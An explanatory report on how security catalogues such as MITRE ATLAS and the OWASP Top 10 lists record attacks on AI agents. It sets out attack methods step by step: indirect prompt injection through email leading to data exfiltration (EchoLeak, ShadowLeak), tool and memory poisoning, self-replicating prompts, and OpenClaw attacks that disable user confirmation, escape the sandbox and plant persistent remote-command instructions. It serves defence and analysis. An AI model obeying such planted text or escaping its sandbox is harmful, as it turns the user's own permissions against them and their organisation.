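# Can security standards and threat taxonomies keep pace with new attacks on AI agents?

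## AI agents, the attacks on them and the catalogues that list them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and often a memory, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. For example, an agent connected to a company's mailbox and customer database can find an unpaid invoice, look up the customer and send a reminder. These connections also make agents worth attacking, because anyone who can steer an agent's decisions can use the mailbox and database too.

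Several bodies keep public lists of such attacks so that defenders do not each have to discover them alone. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, records the techniques attackers use. OWASP, a foundation of software security volunteers, ranks the most serious risks. The CVE program assigns numbers to individual flaws in products. NIST, the US standards institute, and the formal standards bodies write taxonomies and requirements. This report calls all of these "catalogues", though they differ widely in what they list and how fast they can change.

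### The parts of an agent

Official definitions agree that an AI agent combines a model with tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. (The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, the term that US agencies adopted in late 2026 for what they had called AI.) The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives a fuller list: the model, external tools, external data, memory, planning workflows and the privileges that let the agent act.

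Five parts of an agent matter for the attacks discussed here: its model, instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The model reads and produces text, and everything the agent does starts as model output. The instructions come from the developer, who writes a system prompt setting out how the agent should behave and which tools it has, and from the user, who types in the task. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or running a command. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol for connecting models to outside tools and data. Memory carries information from one task or session to the next. Permissions determine what the tools may access or change, and they normally reflect the authority of the user or the employer, regardless of who wrote the text the agent is reading.

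Most of the security problems with agents follow from how these parts work together. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built around the agent's context, a single text that grows as the agent works. The context starts with only the system prompt, and the user's request is added next. The agent sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a decision to call a tool. If the model calls a tool, the agent runs it, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again, until the model returns a final answer. Once the agent fetches a web page written by a stranger, that page is therefore in the same text as the developer's rules.

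Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that many failures of a chatbot with no tools end with bad output unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent acts on its own output, and the result feeds its next decision, so a corrupted step can carry over into later ones.

### From an email to a data leak

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text directly into the system or place it in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which is called indirect injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an agent acting for a user with a legitimate task consults an outside source that the attacker partly controls. The paper credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2023.

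Suppose that a company gives its staff an agent that can search their mail and the shared documents. An attack on it might run like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Most of it looks ordinary, but one passage addresses the agent, perhaps in formatting that a human reader will not see.
2. Some days later the employee asks the agent a routine question, for instance to summarise recent messages about a supplier.
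3. The agent searches the mailbox and adds the attacker's email, with the other results, to its context.
4. The model treats the planted passage as an instruction. Its next decision is to look for confidential files, and the search succeeds because the agent has the employee's permissions.
5. The agent places what it found in something that travels outside the company. This could be a message, a web request or the address of an image that the employee's software loads automatically. The attacker collects the data at the other end.

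The employee did nothing wrong at any point, and need not have opened the email.

In a controlled demonstration, a very similar attack called EchoLeak worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the security firm Aim found the weakness in January 2025, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. The attack got past a filter built to detect injected prompts and a mechanism that removed links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft domain that the security settings already approved. Microsoft fixed the problem in its own hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That paper also discusses ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to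 Gmail. In ShadowLeak, the outgoing request came from the provider's servers rather than the user's machine, so the victim's own monitoring could have missed it.

Both cases are awkward for defenders because each step looks legitimate by itself. Agents are supposed to receive email, read documents that the user may read and open public web addresses. Security specialists call this pattern the "confused deputy", an older term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate it with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

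Two other attack classes, or families of attacks that share a mechanism, will come up often. Tool poisoning hides instructions in the description or output of a tool that the agent trusts. The model reads tool descriptions to decide which tools to call, so a poisoned description can influence the agent before it uses the tool. Memory poisoning plants false information or instructions in the agent's memory, which the agent later retrieves and treats as trustworthy. One successful attack may therefore influence tasks long afterwards, and if several agents share a memory, it can also affect agents that the attacker never interacted with.

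The names of these attacks are not settled. Baek and colleagues, for example, use "tool poisoning" only for tampered descriptions and registrations, and put tampered outputs under a separate heading. The disagreement is small, but anyone counting catalogue entries has to decide whether those are one attack or two.

Agents also do harmful things that no attacker asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA call serious cases "control incidents", and their definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. These incidents are separate from the attacks that the catalogues here cover.

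### Why these are not ordinary software flaws

The natural comparison is with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

Prompt injection has no such cure at present. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that many experienced security people assume the two are alike. A database is designed to treat commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In his example, a job candidate sends a recruiter's CV-scoring system a CV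 with a hidden line telling the model to approve it. Instructions and data share one channel, which *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) treats as a property of the architecture. Choi and colleagues likewise say the root cause is that no boundary is enforced inside the context.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by training models to give priority to instructions from the proper source, marking outside content as data, and running detectors over it. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was. He therefore recommends designing systems on the assumption that some injections will get through. His view is a judgement about current language models, not a proof about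 all possible ones.

An agent's behaviour also varies between runs. A database parser handles the same input the same way every time, but a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so an injected email that fails once can succeed the next time. Small changes in wording also matter. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports success rates from 0 to 100% for different wordings of one attack. Ten failed attempts are therefore only weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. This makes it hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a product is vulnerable, and much security record-keeping depends on having one.

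Developers can patch conventional bugs in agent software, such as a missing permission check. But often the weakness is the model's tendency to follow instructions in text it reads, and there is no line of code to patch. A vendor can then usually close only the particular route that an attack took. Much practical advice therefore concerns what the agent is able to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending it.

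Limiting what an agent can do may still leave attackers a way to take data. *MATRA* (2026) describes a case in which a malicious customer tries to make a support agent leak other customers' records. Running the agent's commands in a container without network access blocks one way out, but the messaging tool runs outside the container, so data can still leave through it. In this analysis, the risk drops to "moderate" only when the operator also restricts whom the agent may email and removes suspicious links from its replies. It falls no lower because the injection remains possible.

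A conventional catalogue entry describes a flaw in certain versions of a product and the update that removes it. EchoLeak fitted that form well enough to receive a number, CVE-2025-32711. Indirect prompt injection in general has no CVE number, because a CVE record describes a vulnerability in particular products and nearly every agent shares this weakness to some degree. The general problem has to go into a different kind of catalogue.

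### Five kinds of catalogue

It is easiest to tell the catalogues apart by the question that each one answers for its reader.

A technique catalogue describes how attackers carry out attacks. MITRE ATLAS, the main one for AI, breaks attacks into numbered techniques. A ranked risk list orders risks by importance. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. A flaw register records which products have known flaws, and the CVE program is the standard example. A taxonomy arranges attacks in categories according to stated criteria, as NIST does in its series on adversarial machine learning. A control standard lists required controls, which are safeguards that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. ETSI, a European standards body, publishes one for AI systems as TS 104 223.

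| Kind of catalogue | Example | Publisher | Usual form of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique catalogue | ATLAS | MITRE | Versioned releases that add or revise techniques |
| Ranked risk list | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | A new edition of the whole list |
| Flaw register | CVE List | CVE program | One record at a time, continuously |
| Taxonomy | *Adversarial Machine Learning* | NIST | Dated editions, after a public draft |
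| Control standard | TS 104 223 | ETSI | Numbered versions of the standard |

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) divides the sources differently, into those that deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and adversaries. ATLAS fits easily under adversaries. OWASP's guide to AI security goes under vulnerabilities, although the review notes that the guide is not a vulnerability database. This awkward fit is a reason to separate ranked lists and control standards from registers of flaws, which give little help to a reader deciding what to fix first.

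The table leaves out the incident group in that review. The largest database in the group, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, including a pedestrian's death caused by a self-driving car and a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition. It collects AI harms of every sort and is most useful as evidence of consequences. It is not meant to list attack methods.

After reading about EchoLeak, a security manager could check the flaw register to see whether a product she uses was affected. The severity may still be unclear, since Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. A technique catalogue would help her staff rehearse the attack against other products, a ranked list would help her argue for a budget, and a control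 standard would give her auditor something to check. The taxonomy supplies agreed categories, without which it is hard to cross-reference entries among the other four.

How a catalogue is updated also affects how quickly it can cover new attacks. Each CVE record can be published separately, whereas a taxonomy is published as a whole edition. The last final edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025. NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with public comment open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. An attack class that researchers first described in the summer of 2025 would have waited more than a year for even a draft edition that could include it. Some of that delay allows time for review and stable wording, which people who write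 contracts and audits need.

### Four ways to measure keeping pace

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners count the "immaturity of relevant standards" among the things that make agents riskier. Many practitioners would probably agree, but the claim is hard to test as it stands. Splitting "keeping pace" into four measures makes it testable.

Delay is the time from the first public description of an attack class to its first entry in a given catalogue. The date of the first description is often debatable, because a blog post and a research paper may describe the same mechanism under different names. Coverage is the share of known attacks that a catalogue includes. It depends on whose list of known attacks is used as the total, and a simple count can overstate the coverage of a catalogue that splits one attack across several entries or combines two attacks that need different defences.

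Usefulness for defence is harder to establish, because someone has to build a defence from the entry and test it against the attack, then against a variant that the entry does not describe. Adoption is how much organisations use a catalogue and what they use it for. In some sense, a company has adopted a framework whether it cites it in a sales document or tests its agents against every entry.

A catalogue can do well on one measure and badly on another. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and in December 2025 David C reported that OWASP ranked it first among attacks on language model applications. That is a good record on delay and coverage. But he warned in the same article that the problem may never be fully solved, so listing it quickly did not give anyone a way to stop it. Conversely, a strict limit on whom an agent may email will hinder data thieves even if no catalogue has described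 their methods yet.

The sections below test each of the four measures, starting with the way MITRE decides what counts as a technique.

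## How MITRE ATLAS records attack techniques

MITRE launched ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) in June 2021 and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and much larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research arm of MITRE whose member companies help with the work, defines ATLAS in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (2024) as covering techniques "observed in real-world attacks and realistic demonstrations". The demonstrations come from security researchers and from red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. ATT&CK does not accept an attack based on a demonstration alone, which largely explains why ATLAS can list new attacks on agents sooner.

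### The parts of the catalogue

A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining a foothold or getting data out. Each tactic has numbered techniques for reaching that goal, some of which are divided into sub-techniques. Each case study describes the steps of one attack and the technique used in each. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent a technique from succeeding.

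The email attack in the previous section would involve at least three techniques. The hidden passage is an indirect LLM Prompt Injection, which MITRE files under the tactic Execution. Searching the company's documents through the agent counts as Data from AI Services, under Collection. If the agent then sends the results out with one of its tools, that counts as Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Two companies that suffer this attack through different products can describe it in the same terms, and a third can check its defences against each step.

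ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers gaining access to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on. The overlap is useful because intrusions often mix old and new methods. For example, an attacker may steal a password by phishing and then target the company's AI agent.

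MITRE sorts case studies into incidents and exercises. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who led ATLAS and the Center, give an example of each. In the ShadowRay incident, unknown attackers exploited a missing authorisation check in Ray, a tool for running AI workloads, to steal credentials and use other people's computing power. In the Morris II exercise, researchers built a prompt that made an email assistant leak personal data and copy the prompt into its replies, spreading it to other assistants. MITRE added a technique for self-replicating prompts even though nobody was using Morris II in attacks outside the experiment.

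### One entry in detail: AI Agent Context Poisoning

For example, ATLAS entry AML.T0080, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, describes an attacker manipulating the context an agent's model uses, which changes the agent's behaviour for longer than a single reply. ATLAS lists the technique under the tactic Persistence, the goal of keeping access to a system after first getting in.

The technique has two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread. Memory is what the previous section called memory poisoning. Thread covers instructions planted in a conversation, which stay in effect until the conversation ends. MITRE's example, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* and its companion pages, is an agent in a shared Slack channel. One malicious message from a participant can change how the agent later treats everyone else in the channel.

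The entry contains little about defence. PromptRiskDB lists one mitigation for the technique, Memory Hardening, with a sentence explaining that it can help protect memory from manipulation. Its page for Thread lists none. MITRE's own OpenClaw report, discussed below, matched context poisoning with six mitigations in February 2026, including logging and separating an agent's components. An engineer would still have to work out what to log and where to separate the components. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive methods, links attacks to defences through the things that both act on, such as files, but MITRE had not defined any of these things for this technique.

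### From an outside report to a published entry

The first large group of agent techniques came from outside MITRE, from Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. Zenity kept an open-source list of attacks, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, drawn from its own conference research and other people's published work. An earlier collaboration in 2025 had produced a case study in which an outsider takes over Microsoft 365 Copilot. As Zenity Labs describe it, an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details and gets the attacker's answer.

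In autumn 2025, MITRE and Zenity adapted part of Zenity's matrix for ATLAS. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques. Some, like context poisoning, change how an agent behaves. Others cover finding out which tools and data an agent can reach, or which events activate it. The rest cover stealing credentials and collecting or sending out data through the agent. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 additions for that release because it also includes a form of prompt injection that waits for a trigger. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation, so anyone comparing the two versions by name alone would mistake it for a new technique.

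Zenity has a commercial interest in how the industry classifies these threats. That is a reason to check the evidence behind each entry, but it doesn't make the entries wrong.

The usual route into ATLAS runs as follows:

1. Someone documents an attack. They may publish it, or report it through AI Incident Sharing, a scheme that MITRE (2024) launched with more than 15 companies. Liaghati and Baker explain that members share incidents under an agreement and that MITRE can remove identifying details before passing them on.
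2. The contributor proposes a case study, a technique or a mitigation. The ATLAS website checks an uploaded case study against a fixed format, according to MITRE's documentation as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it.
3. MITRE's staff and their partners break the attack into steps and match the steps with existing techniques.
4. If a step fits nothing in the catalogue, they can write a new technique.
5. MITRE publishes the result in a data file, which supplies the website and other tools.

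SesameOp is a clear example of the fourth step. Its backdoor received orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, so the attacker's traffic looked like normal use of an AI service. Zenity contributed the case study, which inspired a new technique, AI Service API, in the first ATLAS update of 2026. The same update added AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an agent that browses for a user into clicking or copying something harmful. Zenity illustrates this second technique with a hypothetical story about a procurement team.

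### How technique maturity lets entries appear early

Since September 2025, ATLAS has given each technique a maturity level based on the strength of the evidence for its use. A "feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and a "realized" one has been used by a threat actor in a real incident. MITRE can therefore publish a technique that no threat actor is known to have tried, and readers who want only proven threats can filter it out.

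Context poisoning shows the benefit of having an entry in place before researchers need it. In February 2026, about five months after the entry appeared, Microsoft reported 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies over 60 days to plant promotional preferences in AI assistants' memories. Microsoft's researchers filed them under the Memory sub-technique, according to Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned*. The entry may not have preceded the attacks themselves, since companies may have been doing this before anyone looked.

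In PromptRiskDB's May 2026 copy of the main entry, the level was still "demonstrated". MITRE may not count self-promoting companies as threat actors, or nobody may have revised the rating. Either way, a reader who filtered for "realized" techniques would have missed one that Microsoft was already seeing in use.

The rule for ATT&CK is much stricter. MITRE's *Contribute* page excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and anything seen only in red-team exercises. Contributors must show where real adversaries used a behaviour, name the closest existing techniques and explain how theirs differs. Many contributions strengthen an existing entry instead of creating a new one.

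Comparing the two catalogues gives a rough idea of how much delay the stricter rule adds. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced AI-focused techniques in version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026. The Japanese security reporter 三村 (2026) notes in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that they include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. ATLAS had listed data theft through an agent's tools 13 months earlier. Some of that gap must come from ATT&CK's schedule, since its content changes only about every six months.

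Maturity measures the evidence for an attack, not how common or damaging it is. A technique that one researcher demonstrated once has the same maturity level as one that red teams use every week. MITRE nevertheless uses maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood in its OpenClaw report. The proxy is weakest for new attacks, because a low level may only mean that few people have looked for them.

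### From quarterly to monthly releases

The update page listed 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months. The longest gap ran from March to October 2024. Some updates added no techniques. MITRE's release note shows that the second, in July 2021, changed only the website. The third added two case studies but no techniques. In December 2024, Liaghati and Baker were still inviting contributions to a "bi-annual major update".

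Releases then became more frequent. Version 5.1.0 came out in November 2025 and version 5.4.0 in February 2026. By May, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) had reported monthly releases in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. MITRE also began numbering versions by date.

| ATLAS release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 30 | 17 | 13 |
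| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 101 | 69 (inferred) | 57 |

The figures for the first three releases come from MITRE's own notes, starting with its launch announcement (MITRE, 2021). Those for November 2025 come from MITRE's changelog, as quoted in Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. For May 2026, the count of 101 techniques comes from MITRE's data file and the count of 57 case studies from CyberDefenders. EC-Council, a certification body, also gives 57 case studies but lists 170 techniques, presumably because it includes sub-techniques. The 69 in the table is 170 minus 101. Comparing EC-Council's 170 with MITRE's 66 makes ATLAS's growth look much faster than it was.

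ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first 51 months and 35 in the next eight. Over the whole period, the number of tactics barely changed, going from 16 to 15 by September 2025 and then back to 16. Attackers' goals therefore seem fairly stable, and MITRE has mostly been recording new ways of reaching them. These totals cover attacks on all AI systems, so they don't establish how many techniques concern agents.

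Much of the recent growth came through Secure AI, a project that the Center began in June 2024 with support from member companies. In its second phase, the team planned to collect data from real-world observations, turn it into structured updates to ATLAS and speed up the sharing of incidents (Sundar, 2025, *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*). When that phase ended in May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. They also credited the project with easier ways to submit entries, the maturity filter and the move to monthly releases. The participants included Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks.

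### The OpenClaw investigation

The monthly schedule is still too slow when a product spreads in days. MITRE handles such cases through a faster process, which it first used for OpenClaw in February 2026.

OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through chat applications. It can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight, and users can extend it with packages called skills. People adopted it quickly, and security researchers began publishing ways to attack it. MITRE (2026) investigated four incidents.

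The first case dates from 25 January. A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. He could read the agent's configuration file, which contained passwords and keys for connected services. He then got the agent to use its skills for him by typing requests into the chat interface, and gained full administrator rights inside the container where it ran.

A day later, researchers shared a skill on ClawdHub, a public registry, with a hidden malicious prompt that could make a user's agent run any code the attacker chose. They also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it showed more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

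The third incident, on 1 February, needed only one click on a malicious link. The web page behind the link connected to the OpenClaw gateway on the victim's machine and changed the agent's settings to switch off user confirmation and move the agent outside its sandbox. The attacker could then run commands directly on the computer. This was the only one of the four incidents for which MITRE's report gave a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253.

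On 3 February the security firm HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use a web page to take lasting control of the AI agent OpenClaw. Text on the page imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to structure its model's input, causing the model to call a tool that ran a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, and from then on the agent took new commands from a remote server.

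MITRE's team broke each of four attacks into steps and matched the steps with ATLAS techniques. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* lists ten steps and ten techniques for the first case. The team then combined the attacks in one graph to find recurring techniques. Prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration were among the most common. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these recurring techniques "chokepoints". In principle, a defence at a chokepoint blocks several attacks at once. However, the sample is small, and it reflects what researchers chose to try.

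The report came out on 9 February, 15 days after the first incident and six days after the last. It included four new case studies, and MITRE said the investigation had found seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". That number is hard to check because the report's summary table lists 14 techniques without marking the new ones. At least six of the 14 had been in ATLAS since September 2025. MITRE also wrote that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere, which seems inconsistent with calling any of them unique.

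MITRE could move this quickly only because it accepted researchers' evidence. It called the four cases incidents, but security researchers carried out all of them, and PromptRiskDB's copy of the first case study classes it as an exercise. Under the ATT&CK rule, none of them would have justified a new technique.

Defensive advice took longer to appear than descriptions of the attacks. The mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation" for three of the 14 techniques: the malicious link, the escape from the sandbox to the host computer, and the change to the agent's configuration. The catalogue had covered the last of these early, adding Modify AI Agent Configuration with the Zenity techniques about five months before. In February the report still recommended no defence against it.

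### Few controls, and the case for requiring evidence

By design, ATLAS adds an attack only after someone has found and shared it and MITRE has written it up, so it leaves out methods that only criminals know. Critics can also fairly object that it tells defenders little about what to do. A broad entry can hide a specific problem. Akto, a vendor of agent security software, complained that ATLAS had no technique named for the Model Context Protocol, so teams had to file attacks on the protocol under more general headings.

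But a catalogue with no evidence requirement would be worse, particularly for agents, because researchers can produce almost unlimited variations on a prompt injection and most will never matter. For ATT&CK, MITRE says it prioritises behaviours that adversaries commonly use and that clear public references support. Defenders need both criteria because they have to choose what to work on first and may want to check the original report. ATLAS still requires evidence, but accepts a research result. That seems a reasonable compromise for a field where researchers often find attacks before criminals are seen using them.

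The complaint about controls is stronger, because ATLAS's mitigations lack detail. "Memory Hardening", for example, does not specify who may write to an agent's memory, how long an entry should last or how an auditor could tell whether a company had done the work. The number of mitigations is not really the problem. ATT&CK's main section has 44 mitigations for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, about one for every 16, while ATLAS has about one for every five, based on EC-Council's count of 35 mitigations.

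Secure AI has started work on playbooks for imitating attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, according to Cunningham and Dotter. It plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automated attack exercises. This would be more practical than longer descriptions, because a company could run the attack against its own system and find out whether its defences stop it.

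## How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP writes its lists for security teams with limited time that need to decide which risks to deal with first. Each list ranks ten risks by importance and gives attack scenarios and defences for every one. ATLAS lists about 100 techniques without ranking them, so a team using it has to set its own priorities.

OWASP publishes two ranked lists of AI security risks. The Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications first appeared in 2023 and reached its third edition in August 2026. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared in December 2025. Votes alone decided the order of the LLM list until the 2026 edition, when OWASP also began to count recorded incidents. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used only the incident count.

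### From proposals to a published list

Volunteers write OWASP's lists, which nobody is obliged to follow. For the first edition in 2023, contributors spent about a month proposing risks and wrote up 43. They cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams then revised each entry, and OWASP invited public comments. Hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the newest edition, according to OWASP (2026).

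An expert vote is most useful early on, when few attacks have happened and there is little other evidence. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out. But a vote measures what practitioners worry about, and some of them work for companies that sell protection. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. These ties are a good reason to want a second kind of evidence, though they don't show that the votes are biased.

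The table shows how the ten current risks ranked in each edition. The 2025 edition is dated 18 November 2024 and the 2026 edition 3 August 2026.

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who should not have it | 6 | 2 | 2 |
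| Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package is not what it claims to be | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with data that the model learns from or retrieves | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Requests use up computing power or money without limit | 4 | 10 | 6 |
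| Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong but believable answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions or settings that users should not see | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search expose private documents or retrieve planted ones | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

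The ranks come from a comparison by Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing agents. OWASP has renamed several entries since 2023. For example, Model Denial of Service became Unbounded Consumption, and Overreliance became Misinformation. Two entries from 2023 are no longer separate because OWASP merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and divided Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain.

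OWASP numbers the risks by rank, so an identifier without a year is ambiguous. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption, so a contract or test report that cites only the old number could be misread. On 12 August, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026).

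More than 20 months passed between the last two editions, and by the end of that time MITRE was updating ATLAS monthly, but OWASP added no new categories in 2026. For instance, it put instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code from coding assistants under Improper Output Handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have splintered the list for no gain. The document still grew from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. Broad categories make sense for a list that people use to set priorities, but their titles are a poor guide to whether the list covers a particular new attack.

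### The model as component and as actor

In the 2026 edition, OWASP drew a boundary between its two lists for the first time. The LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application. Once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems, the risk belongs on the agentic list. A model that summarises customer reviews for a website is a component, while the assistant from the first section, which has access to a company's mail, is an actor. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes the division as one between the model layer and the execution layer.

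The agentic list has these ten entries:

1. Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways.
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse: an attacker exploits credentials or permissions that the agent holds.
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: the agent relies on a malicious or altered tool, model or other agent.
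5. Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs harmful code.
6. Memory and Context Poisoning: false information in the agent's memory or context distorts its later decisions.
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges or alters messages between agents.
8. Cascading Failures: one fault spreads through connected agents.
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve harmful actions because they trust the agent.
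10. Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its intended purpose while still appearing legitimate.

OWASP also labels this list a 2026 edition. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that the two lists have separate release cycles, so "the 2026 OWASP Top 10" can mean either list, and they were published eight months apart.

In practice, the two lists overlap. Excessive Agency concerns tools and permissions, yet it ranks third on the list for components. One attack can also fall under several entries on both lists. In the email attack from the first section, the planted passage is Prompt Injection on the LLM list and Agent Goal Hijack on the agentic one. The stolen files count as Sensitive Information Disclosure. If they leave through an automatically loaded image, the 2026 text of Improper Output Handling covers that step too. OWASP advises reading both lists,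 which is sensible for a defender but doesn't help someone counting incidents, who has to decide where each one belongs.

### Adding incidents to the vote

For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built programs called classifiers to sort the records into categories based on their text. 6,639 records had enough detail to classify, and the project excluded the other 1,075 (about 14%) from the ranking.

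OWASP uses the word "incidents" loosely to cover all of these records. Vulnerability databases list product flaws, including some, such as EchoLeak, that researchers found and vendors fixed before any known attack. The count therefore includes potential harm as well as actual harm.

The vote carries 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this split because the list is a consensus product and they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They consider 25% enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents differ widely.

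To see how this could work, suppose that each risk gets one score from 0 to 100 for the vote and another for the incidents. Then:

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

The scores below are illustrative and do not come from OWASP.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
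| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 45 | 20 | 38.75 |

Misinformation is 15 points behind Hidden Context Exposure in the vote but 70 points ahead in the incidents, which is enough to rank it higher overall. With these weights, a risk that trails another in the vote can overtake it only if its lead in the incidents is more than three times the gap in the vote. Sensitive Information Disclosure is 30 points behind Prompt Injection in the vote, so it would need to lead by more than 90 points in the incidents. It leads by 70, so it stays second.

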